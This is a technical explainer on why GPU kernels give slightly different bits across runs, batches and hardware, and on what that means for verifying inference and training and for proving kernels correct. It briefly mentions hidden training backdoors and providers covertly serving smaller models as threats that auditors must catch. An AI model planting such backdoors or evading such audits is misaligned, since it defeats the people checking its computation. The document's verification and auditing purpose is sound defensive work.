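# Nondeterminism in GPU kernels and the verification of neural network computation

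## How a GPU computes a layer, and what counts as the same result

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a table of numbers by a table of learned weights, then usually applies a simple function to every entry of the product. Large networks mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors built to do thousands of small calculations at once. A layer has one exact mathematical result, but a GPU can produce many close approximations to it, because it rounds after almost every step and the last digits depend on the order of the steps. Two runs of the same network on the same input can therefore differ in their final bits. A language model picks each word by comparing scores, so a difference that small can change the text.

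The disagreement is mostly harmless to users, but it complicates checking someone else's computation, because a mismatch may come from cheating, a bug, or rounding alone.

### Threads, blocks and memory

A kernel is a program that a GPU runs in many threads at once, with each thread applying the same code to its own share of the data. NVIDIA's CUDA guide *Programming Model* describes how the hardware organises these threads. Threads run in warps of 32 that execute the same instruction together. The programmer groups threads into blocks of equal size. The arithmetic units sit in streaming multiprocessors (SMs), of which a GPU has tens or hundreds, and all the threads of a block run on a single SM. A launch may involve millions of blocks, so most of them wait to run. NVIDIA guarantees nothing about the order in which blocks run, so a correct kernel has to work in any order.

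Three kinds of memory matter here. Each register belongs to one thread and is on the SM. Shared memory is also on the SM, and every thread of a block can read and write it. Main GPU memory, which NVIDIA calls global memory, is outside the SMs. It is far larger and slower, and all threads can reach it. Only main memory keeps its contents after the kernel ends, and a kernel returns no value. NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels* points out that a numerical result is therefore available afterwards only if the kernel writes it to main memory. This becomes a problem for checkers when a single fused kernel does the work of several, because any values left in registers or shared memory are lost.

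Suppose a layer receives a batch of 4 inputs with 8 numbers each and produces 4 numbers per input. The inputs form a 4×8 matrix A, the weights form an 8×4 matrix W, and the output C is 4×4. Each entry of C is the sum of 8 products. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes the usual method, which divides C into tiles and assigns each tile to one block, which steps through the dimension being summed over, called K. With 2×2 tiles, there are four blocks of four threads, and each thread computes one entry of C. Every block then does the following.

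1. Its threads copy a 2×4 piece of A and a 4×2 piece of W from main memory into shared memory, sixteen numbers in all.
2. They wait at a barrier until the last of them has finished copying.
3. Each thread multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the products, one after another, to a running sum in a register.
4. After another barrier the block fetches the remaining half of K and repeats the multiplication.
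5. Each thread writes its finished sum to its place in C, in main memory.

The order in which the blocks finish doesn't affect the result, because each entry of C is computed by only one thread, which adds the entry's eight products in the same order each time.

Production kernels differ mainly in scale. Their tiles run from 64×64 up to 256×128, K is often in the thousands, and tensor cores (units that multiply small matrices in one instruction) perform the third step. When C is small and K is long, there are too few tiles to keep the GPU busy, so NVIDIA's libraries can also divide K and add up the partial sums at the end. In the small example, this would change p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈, added from left to right, into (p₁ + … + p₄) + (p₅ + … + p₈). The two sums are equal in exact arithmetic but may differ in the floating-point arithmetic a GPU uses.

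### Floating-point numbers and rounding

A floating-point number has fields for a sign, an exponent and a significand. Its value is (−1)^sign × 2^exponent × 1.fraction, where the leading 1 is implicit and the format stores only the fraction. For example, NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation* gives −192 as −1 × 2⁷ × 1.5. The exponent sets the scale and the significand holds a limited number of digits, so most real numbers fall between two representable ones; 2/3, for instance, has an endless binary expansion. The processor normally rounds to the nearest representable number and resolves ties towards the one whose last bit is 0. Subnormal numbers, which are very close to zero, lack the leading 1 and have fewer significant digits.

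The unit roundoff, written u, measures how coarse a format is. Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, states the standard model. If fl() stands for the computed result, then for any one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division

fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

For a format with p significant bits, including the implicit bit, u = 2⁻ᵖ. NVIDIA's tables list "epsilon", which is 2u. The model applies when the result neither overflows the format nor falls in the subnormal range, which is less safe to assume for small formats.

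| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Unit roundoff | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00000006 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.004 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 2⁻⁴ ≈ 0.06 | 448 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 2⁻³ ≈ 0.13 | 57,344 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but about two thirds fewer digits of precision. FP16 has more precision than BF16 but a smaller range. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposes the two FP8 encodings and recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for the gradients used in training. E4M3 has no infinities. It uses those bit patterns for ordinary numbers, which raises its largest value from 240 to 448. Even so, software usually has to multiply a whole table of numbers by a scaling factor before converting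 them, or too many would fall out of range.

Networks rarely add long sums in these small formats. One reason, given by Carson, is that worst-case error bounds for a problem of size n typically require nu < 1, so with u around 10⁻⁴ they stop applying at a dimension of about ten thousand. (Probabilistic analysis can replace n by √n, which allows much larger problems.) Networks usually multiply 16-bit or 8-bit inputs, accumulate the products in FP32, and round the finished sum back to a small format for storage. If two runs differ in the last bit of an FP32 sum, rounding to BF16 usually erases the difference. But when the sum lies almost exactly midway between two BF16 numbers, the two runs can round in different directions, and the difference grows to one BF16 step, which is 65,536 times the FP32 step at that size.

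### Why the order of a sum matters

Rounded addition is not associative, so the same numbers can give different sums when grouped differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three FP16 values, a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1.

Take (a + b) + c. The sum a + b is exactly 0, and adding 1 gives 1.

In a + (b + c), the exact value of b + c is −65503. Neighbouring FP16 numbers are 32 apart at this magnitude, and −65503 lies between −65504 and −65472. It rounds to −65504, which is much nearer, so the 1 is lost. Adding a then gives 0.

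Both answers follow the IEEE 754 standard, which fixes the result of each operation but leaves the order of operations to the program. The number of possible results grows quickly with the length of the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from September 2025, sums eight numbers (10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻² and 1, with their negatives) whose true total is zero. Adding them in ten thousand random orders produced 102 different totals, all close to zero.

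Order is the main source of such differences, but not the only one. Many processors can compute x × y + z as one fused multiply-add, which rounds once, whereas a separate multiplication and addition round twice. In NVIDIA's decimal example, which uses five significant digits and x = 1.0008, computing x² − 1 with a single rounding gives 0.0016006, while rounding x² to 1.0016 before subtracting gives 0.0016000. The compiler often chooses between the two methods, and the programmer may not know which one it used.

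A 2011 NVIDIA white paper warned that changing the number of threads per block "rearranges parentheses in the long string of additions". As the paper advised, a difference between two machines' results is still not by itself evidence that either is wrong.

### Three ways for a result to be the same

The strictest standard of sameness is identical bits, and from here on "same" means identical bits unless a tolerance is mentioned. Checking this requires comparing the bits themselves, because a test of numerical equality can give a different answer. +0 and −0 compare as equal although their bits differ, and NaN ("not a number", the result of 0/0) compares as unequal even to itself.

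Whether two runs agree depends on what changed between them, and people use the word "deterministic" for at least three different properties.

Run-to-run determinism means that the same program on the same machine with the same inputs always returns the same bits. GPUs usually have this property for matrix products, even though their threads finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two 2048×2048 BF16 matrices a thousand times and got the same bits every time. This is consistent with the small example above, where no sum depended on which block came first. A kernel loses the property when many threads add into one memory location in whatever order they finish.

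Batch invariance means that the result for one request does not depend on how many other requests the GPU processes with it. A program can have run-to-run determinism without batch invariance. Another test from the same article ran the first row of a matrix through a multiplication twice, once alone and once with 2,047 other rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1669.25. Each result repeats exactly when the script is run again, but the library adds in a different order for one row than for 2,048. The difference is this large largely because the inputs range from −1000 to 1000 and produce huge terms that mostly cancel, so it should not be taken as typical of a real network.

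The same pattern does appear in real language models, though. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes tests with unmodified serving software and no determinism settings switched on. Repeated runs agreed in every bit when the GPU model, software versions, number format, kernel variant and division of the model among GPUs were held fixed. Changing the batch size could alter the first request's numbers, but changing the words in the neighbouring requests never did. *BlockLock* (2026) likewise reports that repeated runs of single requests agreed fully on each of three hardware platforms, and that results under standard batching showed variation that depended on the dataset. Users of a shared server do not choose the batch size, so a deterministic server can look random to them. vLLM, a widely used serving engine, offers batch invariance as a feature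 on newer NVIDIA GPUs, according to the *Batch Invariance* page of its documentation.

Cross-hardware reproducibility means that different kinds of processor produce the same bits. A server that uses a single kernel configuration for every batch size can give each request the same bits regardless of the other requests in its batch, but those bits can still change on another GPU model. Badash and colleagues give the example of a dot product of two four-element FP16 vectors, (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), whose true value is about 0.002. The tensor cores of an NVIDIA A100 return 0.0020, while those of an L40S return 0. This is a little surprising, because the paper also finds that the L40S generation follows the same arithmetic structure as the A100's. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the deterministic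 serving system LLM-42 ensures reproducibility only within one GPU architecture.

Tensor cores are one of several obstacles to getting the same result on different hardware. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) built a language model whose training steps anyone can replay on ordinary hardware. They report having to standardize the order of sums, the use of fused multiply-add, the handling of subnormal numbers (Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, NVIDIA's by default do not), and random number generators, which draw different numbers on different platforms from the same seed. They use "reproducibility" only for agreement across hardware and "determinism" for agreement on the same machine. Others use the terms less carefully, so it helps to check which property a claim refers to.

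Of the three properties, cross-hardware reproducibility includes run-to-run determinism but not batch invariance. A program could add from left to right for small batches and in two halves for large ones, and do so identically on every processor. NVIDIA's library for sums offers three reproducibility settings, none of which is defined in terms of batches: not_guaranteed, run_to_run (the default) and gpu_to_gpu. The strictest, gpu_to_gpu, sorts the inputs by exponent into a fixed number of bins so that the total no longer depends on the GPU, and takes 20% to 30% longer on large inputs.

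### Two meanings of verification

"Verification" has two meanings in this field, and they answer different needs.

Verifying a run means establishing that a particular computation followed the declared program on the declared inputs, for example that a provider used the declared weights to answer a specific request. The most direct method is re-execution, where a checker repeats all or part of the work and compares the results. The earlier discussion of sameness applies here because the checker has to know which differences an honest run could produce.

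Proving a kernel correct means showing that the program computes a specified function for every input it may receive, whether or not anyone ever runs it. Testing every input is infeasible, since even the four-element FP16 dot product takes eight 16-bit numbers, which gives 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. A proof also needs an exact specification of what the kernel should compute. The specification must account for rounding, because a kernel that rounds does not compute the textbook function.

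Checking that a provider ran a kernel faithfully doesn't establish that the kernel is correct. If a kernel skips the last column of a matrix whenever the width is odd, an auditor who re-executes it will reproduce the mistake bit for bit, and the provider's run will pass. A proof that the kernel is correct, in turn, doesn't show whether the provider used that kernel, or used it with the promised weights.

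Customers of a compute provider mostly need their runs verified, because they cannot see which model answers them. Badash and colleagues point out that a provider may be tempted to cut costs by serving a smaller model than the one the customer paid for. Auditors of training need to verify a much longer computation. Donaghy and colleagues worry about undisclosed data and about hidden backdoors, which a few training examples can plant and approximate checks may miss. They want auditors to be able to replay a training step on whatever hardware the auditors own, so run-to-run determinism on the developer's cluster is not enough.

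Engineers who deploy kernels written by language models have a different problem. They can run the code as often as they like, and nobody is hiding anything from them, but they need a proof that a kernel which passed its tests on a few dozen matrix shapes will also be correct on untested ones.

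## Atomic updates and races that change results between identical runs

A kernel lacks run-to-run determinism if two identical runs can return different bits. Runs with different batch sizes, library versions or random seeds are not identical, because each of these changes the program or its inputs. Identical runs can still differ, mainly in timing, but this changes the result only if the result depends on the order in which the kernel's blocks or threads run.

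Most kernels, like the small matrix product of the previous section, produce the same result on identical runs. The exceptions are kernels in which many threads update the same memory location, either on purpose through atomic adds or by mistake.

### What an atomic add guarantees

Suppose four threads in different blocks hold the numbers 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and each must add its number to a total in main memory that starts at zero. An ordinary addition takes three steps: the thread reads the total, adds its number, and writes the sum back. If the thread holding 1000 and a thread holding 4 both read 0 before either writes, one writes 1000, the other writes 4, and the later write erases the earlier one.

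With an atomic add, the hardware finishes one thread's read, addition and write before it starts the next thread's, so no contribution is lost. It also returns to each thread the total from just before that thread's addition. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the hardware guarantees every addition but not the order, which depends on which core finishes first.

Now suppose the arithmetic keeps only three significant decimal digits. If the 1000 arrives first, each 4 raises the total to 1004, which rounds back to 1000. If the three 4s arrive first, they make 12, and adding 1000 gives 1012, which rounds to 1010. If only one 4 arrives before the 1000, the answer is again 1000, and if two do, it is 1010, because 1008 rounds up. The program therefore has two possible answers, and its code does not determine which one it produces.

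Unlike floating-point addition, integer addition is exact, so an atomic integer counter reaches the same total in any order. But the value each thread gets back still depends on when its add runs, and some kernels use that value.

The differences in a floating-point sum are tiny at first. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) added a million 64-bit numbers in shuffled orders and found relative differences of a few parts in 10¹⁵. Even that can matter in scientific software, because some tests of the chemistry program CP2K accept errors no larger than 10⁻¹⁴. When an NVIDIA V100 added every number atomically, the differences did not follow a normal distribution. The cause is unclear because NVIDIA doesn't publish how its scheduler works.

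### Which operations use atomic adds

Atomic adds are convenient when a programmer can't tell in advance which threads will write to the same place. The standard case is index-add, which takes a list of values and a list of positions and adds each value to the output at its position. If the positions are 3, 7 and 3, the first and third values both go to entry 3, and on a GPU two separate threads typically make those updates. Scatter-add works similarly. Graph neural networks, which process linked items such as atoms in a molecule or papers that cite each other, depend heavily on these operations because each node sums the messages from its neighbours.

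Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested the operations that PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, documents as nondeterministic. In a sweep of 10,000 runs on an NVIDIA H100, nine operations gave varying results: three kinds of transposed convolution, cumulative sum, index-add, index-copy, index-put, scatter and scatter-reduce. The variation was easier to observe with large inputs. The documentation was not fully reliable, since requesting a deterministic scatter-reduce produced an error.

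The most important case for language models is the backward pass of attention. Attention lets each token of a text (its query) draw on other tokens (their keys and values). The backward pass, used only in training, computes gradients, which the optimiser uses to adjust the weights. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DASH* why this pass uses atomic adds. FlashAttention, a widely used fused attention kernel, divides the keys and values among the SMs. The gradient for a key is a sum over queries, which one SM can accumulate alone, but the gradient for a query is a sum over keys, so each SM holds only part of it. By default, the SMs add these parts to main memory atomically. According to *FoldAttention* (2026), nondeterministic attention kernels gave bitwise identical results across runs on at most 8% of the matrix shapes tested. Generating text involves only the forward pass, which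 usually contains no atomic adds.

### Fixing the order, and what it costs

For a plain sum, the usual replacement is a fixed tree. Each block adds its numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on until it has one partial sum, which it writes to its own slot in main memory. Once all the blocks have finished, a final step adds the slots in a fixed order. The blocks can use an atomic integer counter to detect when to start this step. Each block increments the counter as it finishes, and the last one to do so performs the final step. The order of the additions stays the same even if a different block finishes last in another run.

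Making a parallel sum deterministic adds very little time. Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed a hundred sums of about 4.2 million numbers each. On the V100, a tree whose last stage used atomic adds took 6.46 milliseconds and a fully deterministic tree took 6.47. The gap reached 7.8% on a newer NVIDIA GH200, and on an AMD MI250X a deterministic version was the fastest. Using atomic adds for everything took 872 milliseconds on the V100, because millions of additions had to update one memory location in turn. The researchers saw no reason to use atomic adds for a parallel sum.

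Index-add is harder to make deterministic because the values that must be added together are known only at run time. *Reproducibility of CUDAExtension*, a discussion on the PyTorch forum, recommends sorting the values by position and giving each thread one segment of the sorted list. For a 1,000×1,000 input on the H100, PyTorch's deterministic index-add took 161 microseconds, while the atomic version took about 13.

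Attention kernels often use a semaphore, a shared variable that records which block may add its result next. A block that has finished its part of a query gradient waits for its turn before adding it. FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode that works this way, and Qiang and colleagues measured up to 37.9% lower throughput with it. *FoldAttention* reports that deterministic mode takes 24% more time in FlashAttention-3 and 19% more in FlashAttention-4.

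Much of the loss comes from poor scheduling. Suppose each of n SMs holds one group of keys and works through n tiles of queries, spending time c to compute each part and time r to add it. If all the SMs begin with the same query tile, they finish computing together and then queue, so the last one waits (n − 1)r. With m attention heads (separate copies of the operation within a layer), the total is

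m·n·(c + r) + (n − 1)·r.

Qiang and colleagues stagger the starts. SM 0 begins with tile 0, SM 1 with tile 1, and so on around the circle, so two SMs never add to the same tile at once and the last term disappears. The possible gain is larger when each token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because the SMs then have unequal amounts of work. Pairing long tasks with short ones cuts the total in their model of the GPU from roughly m·n·(c + r) to m·(n + 1)·(c + r)/2, a reduction of almost half. On real H800 GPUs, the best speedup for the backward pass was 1.28 times. They warn that the model simplifies GPU behavior.

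Other designs avoid waiting. In the protein-folding kernel in *TurboPairFormer* (2026), each block stores its partial sum, and an extra pass adds the sums in a fixed order. This takes extra memory, and each partial sum is rounded to BF16 before the final FP32 addition. Semaphores would have been awkward because, for one of the gradients, each tile would have needed a chain of 192 turns. The standard FlashAttention code in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, instead recomputes some values so that no two blocks share an output. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this takes 40% more arithmetic.

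*FoldAttention* uses a sum whose result doesn't depend on the order of the additions, so blocks can add their parts whenever they are ready. Switching that kernel's query gradient back to ordinary atomic adds made it only 1.0% faster. A training step for a billion-parameter model took within 0.5% of the time it took with nondeterministic kernels, and three training runs of 2,000 steps each ended with identical weights. These results suggest that deterministic attention gradients no longer need to be much slower than nondeterministic ones, at least in a kernel designed for them.

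### A thousand trainings with one nondeterministic operation

Each training step builds on the result of the last, so small differences can build up over many steps. Shanmugavelu and colleagues showed this in 2024 with GraphSAGE, a small graph neural network. They trained it to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects, using the words in each paper and the citations between them. They removed every source of variation except the atomic index-add and trained the network 1,000 times, with ten passes over the data in each run.

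The result was 1,000 different sets of weights. All the models reached a similar loss, but nobody could have reproduced a particular model, even on the same machine.

They also switched the nondeterministic operation on and off separately for training and for inference (running the finished model). With it off in both, the outputs were identical every time. Using it only in inference changed 12% of the output values on average, compared with 16% when it was used only in training and 21% when it was used in both. The relative differences averaged only a few parts per million. Deterministic training took 0.48 seconds and nondeterministic training took 0.18, which helps explain why people left the atomic version on.

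### Data races and nondeterministic results

*RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data races from nondeterministic results, which people often treat as the same thing. Either can occur without the other. A data race is a conflict between memory accesses, at least one of them a write, that no synchronization puts in order. A result is nondeterministic when the same input can produce different outputs.

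The four-thread sum is nondeterministic without having a race. The hardware handles the atomic adds one at a time, so there is no race under the usual definitions, but the answer may still be 1000 or 1010. A program can also have a race and give the same result every time. If many threads search a table for negative numbers, and each thread that finds one writes 1 to a shared flag, the writes race because they are unsynchronized, but the flag ends up as 1 whichever write comes last.

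Two runs with different outputs are enough to show nondeterminism, whereas showing a race requires details of what happened inside the run and depends on which of several definitions of a race one adopts. A kernel that passes a race detector may therefore still return different bits from one run to the next. In the same study, NVIDIA's own checking tool, Compute Sanitizer, reported nothing on three heavily optimised fused kernels, but this did not establish that the kernels were deterministic or that they computed the right function.

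### Finding nondeterminism by delaying threads

Running a kernel twice and comparing the outputs can miss a fault that appears only with rare timing. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues built a determinism tester that provokes such timing. It is the first stage of RESOLVE, whose later stages simplify a kernel and prove that it matches a reference. The tester adds instructions to the compiled program, so it needs no source code and works for any programming language. It goes through the kernel three times.

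1. It counts the memory accesses, to learn how much there is to record. Typical kernels in the study made between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰.
2. It records the address and thread of each access, sampling whole blocks if there are too many, and looks for pairs that touch the same bytes where at least one is a write. It notes whether each pair lies in shared or main memory, and whether the threads belong to one warp, one block or different blocks.
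3. It runs the kernel again with random delays of up to 5,000 clock cycles before the accesses that might conflict, and compares all of memory, bit for bit, with an undelayed run.

A pair of accesses found in the second pass may not be a fault, because properly synchronized accesses look the same in the recording. The tester reports a problem only if the bits change.

The study applied this method to 100 kernels that a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had written for KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks. All of them had passed the benchmark's tests, which accept small numerical differences. Forty-one had no possible conflicts, so delays were unnecessary. The counting pass alone revealed that two of the kernels the benchmark had accepted were empty and made no memory accesses.

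The researchers measured how much the tester misses by having an AI agent inject synchronization faults, for example by deleting a barrier or making several threads write to one location. In 202 of 400 attempts, the agent found nothing suitable to change, and in another 55 it produced kernels that failed to run. The tester caught 92 of the remaining 143 faulty kernels.

Of the 51 faults the tester missed, 31 were harmless. Three were in code that never runs, and 28 created races that never changed the final output, so those kernels were still deterministic and there was nothing for the test to detect. The tester missed the other 20, which were real failures, because the conflict was between threads of a single warp and it cannot delay one of those threads relative to another. Excluding the 31 harmless faults, it caught 92 of 112.

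Repeated runs without any delays exposed 90 of the 92 injected faults. This is mainly because injected faults tend to be blatant, and it doesn't mean that delays have little value, as the larger kernels below show. The tester can't force a conflict between blocks that never run at the same time, or slow down asynchronous loads, so a clean result is good evidence of determinism but not proof.

Requiring bit-identical results means rejecting an otherwise correct kernel that deliberately uses floating-point atomic adds. Only one of the 100 kernels used them this way. The share would presumably be higher among training kernels because of how attention gradients are computed.

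### Mega-kernels and dropped tokens

A mega-kernel fuses a large part of a model, sometimes all of it, into one launch. Blocks that would otherwise belong to separate kernels then have to coordinate through main memory, which leaves more room for mistakes. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues tested three mega-kernels and found nondeterministic output in all of them, with four separate causes. (A fourth mega-kernel, Mirage, hung under the tester, and they could not work out why.)

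Two of the causes are bugs in LUCE, which runs all 24 layers of a small Qwen language model in one launch. LUCE makes its blocks wait for each other by counting arrivals at a barrier. Block 0 resets the counters for the next round, but other blocks may already be arriving by then, and the instruction meant to prevent this only synchronizes threads within one block. The other bug is in the attention code, where the address calculation leaves out the block and head numbers. As a result, several blocks write temporary values to the same part of main memory and can overwrite each other's values.

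The other two causes occur in FlashMoE and FastMoE, which serve mixture-of-experts models. In these models, one part of each layer has many alternative copies, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. An expert may have a fixed capacity. When it is full, the system drops some of the tokens assigned to it, and those tokens go without that expert's output.

Suppose an expert has room for two tokens and the router assigns it three: A, B and C. In a simple implementation, each token's thread atomically adds 1 to a counter and receives the previous value. The tokens whose threads receive 0 and 1 are kept, and the third is dropped. If the threads reach the counter in the order A, B, C, the expert drops C, but if the order is C, A, B, it drops B. FlashMoE reserves places with atomic operations, and FastMoE removes excess tokens with an atomic subtraction. In both, which tokens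 are dropped depends on the order in which blocks reach the atomic operation.

Here the race changes which work the model does. The expert processes A and B in one run and C and A in another, so a checker who allows for small rounding differences has no reason to expect the outputs to be close. Unlike in the sums above, rounding plays no part. The counter holds integers and reaches 3 every time, so higher precision would not help.

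Whether this is a bug is still under discussion. Every reference implementation the researchers know of drops the same tokens each time, and neither system's paper mentions that its own implementation doesn't. The systems drop tokens only when an expert is full, and the tests overloaded the experts on purpose, so the results don't show how often the problem arises in normal use.

AI agents wrote repairs for all four causes.

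| Kernel | Repair | Change in latency |
|---|---|---|
| LUCE, barrier | Order the counter reset against arriving blocks | −1.4% |
| LUCE, temporary memory | Add the block and head numbers to the address | −1.6% |
| FlashMoE | Reserve places independently of arrival order | +0.8% |
| FastMoE | Drop tokens independently of arrival order | +10.5% |

Each LUCE figure compares an original version with one that contains both repairs, and the researchers attribute the small speedups to noise. Only FastMoE became noticeably slower. After its repair, its output matched a plain PyTorch version bit for bit. The evidence for the other repairs is weaker, since they counted as successful once the tester could no longer find any variation. All the bugs except the barrier bug had needed delays to appear consistently, so repeating the runs without delays could easily have missed those three.

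### Identifying a GPU from its atomic order

The order in which threads reach a shared counter is partly random, but it also depends on the individual chip strongly enough to identify it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) made threads across a GPU race to increment one counter and recorded the value each thread received. They used a seed to choose the competing threads and vary their delays, so each seed produced a different pattern.

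The experiment used 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. Eight of the ten runs served as a register, and each remaining run was matched to the closest entry. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified the right GPU every time. Patterns from one chip varied between runs, occasionally by a lot, but they were usually much closer to each other than to those of another chip.

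A likely physical reason is that the paths from the SMs to their shared memory differ slightly in length and speed. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two GPUs of the same model. Their average delays in reaching the L2 cache, which all SMs share, were almost equal, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the delays of individual SMs followed different patterns on the two chips, with a correlation of only 0.63. Small manufacturing differences could explain this. The two chips may also have different SMs switched off, since each L40 uses only 142 of its 144. These measurements are of delays rather than atomic adds, and they come from a different GPU model, so the link to the H200 result is plausible but untested.

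Tee and Happel want to use the method to check where AI chips are. A server would send a chip a new seed, identify the chip from its response, and use the response time to calculate the maximum distance to the chip. They have not yet tested whether the patterns persist when a chip ages, is transported or changes temperature, or whether someone could simulate a chip quickly enough to fake its response.

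Ordinary calculations can identify a GPU's model but not the individual chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that the rounding deviations of standard floating-point operations are stable across GPUs of one model and differ between models. An auditor with another H200 can therefore hope to reproduce a provider's matrix product exactly, given the same software and settings. But if arrival order determines which tokens the provider's kernel drops, the auditor's chip may drop different ones even when both parties are honest.

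## Matrix multiplication: summation order, kernel choice and tensor-core arithmetic

A matrix product computed without atomic adds returns the same bits every time a program repeats it. But the last bits of a row's result often change when the row is part of a larger batch, or when the program uses a newer library or a different GPU model. The GPU still adds the same products, but in a different order or with different rounding.

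Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, describe the order of a sum as a tree in which the numbers are the leaves and each addition joins two branches. Swapping the two inputs of an addition doesn't change the result, since a + b and b + a round to the same value. If two kernels build the same tree for every output entry and round at the same points, they return the same bits. Many settings that affect a kernel's speed don't change the tree. For example, a kernel can load data several steps before it needs them, as long as it still adds in the original order.

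### One dot product with two answers

Take the dot product of (1000, 4, 4, 4) and (1, 1, 1, 1) in arithmetic that keeps three significant decimal digits. The products are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and their exact sum is 1012.

One kernel keeps a single running sum. It adds 4 to 1000, gets 1004, and rounds back to 1000. The same thing happens twice more, so the answer is 1000.

Another kernel splits the sum in two. The first half is 1000 + 4, which rounds to 1000, and the second half is 4 + 4 = 8. Adding the halves gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

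Both kernels are deterministic from run to run, and neither has a bug. Splitting is more accurate in this example because it adds two of the 4s together before adding them to the 1000. But with the terms −1000, 0, 1000 and 4, the running sum gives the exact answer, 4, and the split sum gives 0.

A fixed order therefore makes the results of one implementation repeatable, but two implementations with different fixed orders can still disagree, as *CertiSum* (2026) points out. Adding exactly and rounding only at the end gives 1010 in every order, but it needs a very wide accumulator. Yang and colleagues give a width of 4,288 bits for dot products of 64-bit numbers, and say such methods take several times the usual work.

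### Tiling, split-K and stream-K

When each block works along the whole of K for its tile, it computes every output entry as one running sum. The tile's height and width don't affect the order of summation by themselves, but they determine how many tiles can be divided among the SMs. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a 1024×1024 output with 128×128 tiles, which has only 64 tiles, too few to occupy a large GPU.

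Split-K creates more parallel work by cutting K into segments and giving each segment of a tile to a different block. Each block produces a partial sum, and the kernel combines these sums with atomic adds or in a fixed order. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library for matrix products, combines them deterministically, according to its manual, *cuBLAS* (2026).

Some kernels in use are nondeterministic. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes repeated runs of a Qwen model whose weights had been compressed to integers. With exllama, one of vLLM's kernels, the output probabilities changed between identical runs, and the kernel's source code contained atomic adds. With marlin, another kernel for the same weights, the runs agreed exactly.

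Split-K can also change a result by far more than a rounding error. Suppose the kernel stores its partial sums in the output format, FP16, whose largest finite value is 65,504. If the first half of a dot product comes to 70,000 and the second half to −10,000, the first half overflows to infinity, even though the total of 60,000 would fit. The manual warns of such overflows, and programmers can prevent them with a setting that keeps partial sums in the wider format.

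Stream-K divides the work more evenly by letting the cuts fall in different places for different tiles. Suppose an output has three tiles, each tile needs four steps along K, and the GPU has two SMs. With one block per tile, one SM computes two tiles, so the job takes eight steps. Stream-K puts the twelve steps in a row and gives six to each SM. The first SM computes tile 1 and the first two steps of tile 2, and the second SM computes the rest. The job takes six steps, plus the time to add the two partial sums for tile 2.

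If the dot product above has one term per step, it comes to 1000 in tile 1 or tile 3 but 1010 in tile 2. A row's result can therefore change when the row moves to another position in a batch of the same size, though Thinking Machines Lab notes that most matrix kernels avoid this. The result also depends on the number of SMs. With four SMs, each takes three steps, every tile has a cut, and the three tiles give 1000, 1010 and 1010.

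### Which kernel the library runs

A program that calls cuBLAS specifies the matrices and the number formats, but usually not which kernel multiplies them. The library contains many kernels and predicts which will be fastest for a given shape and GPU, using heuristics that NVIDIA does not publish in full. Small and large batches often need different kernels. A tensor-core instruction that processes 256 rows at a time would do mostly wasted work on a batch of 32, so the library may use a smaller instruction. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

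The way a program stores a matrix can also affect the result. NVIDIA warns that the same function with the same inputs may not return identical bits if the leading dimension, the GPU architecture or the number of threads changes. The leading dimension is the distance in memory between the starts of consecutive columns.

Different GPU models often give different results for the same matrix product. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports a test of seven matrix products, run through cuBLAS in FP32 on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with identical inputs. The A100 and L40S gave different bits on all seven products, the H100 and L40S on five, and the A100 and H100 on four. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output entries differed, though by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. The researchers attribute the matches to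 cuBLAS happening to select the same kernel on both GPUs. This seems right, because all seven products matched across the three GPUs once they replaced cuBLAS with kernels that fixed the summation order and avoided tensor cores.

New software versions can have the same effect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that major updates to the kernel libraries shifted a model's internal values by 1% to 5% in tests. An update from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100, because it brought no new cuBLAS kernels for that GPU. A driver update could also change results. Some programs ship without finished machine code, and Yang and colleagues point out that the driver then assembles it when the program loads, so a new driver may order the additions differently.

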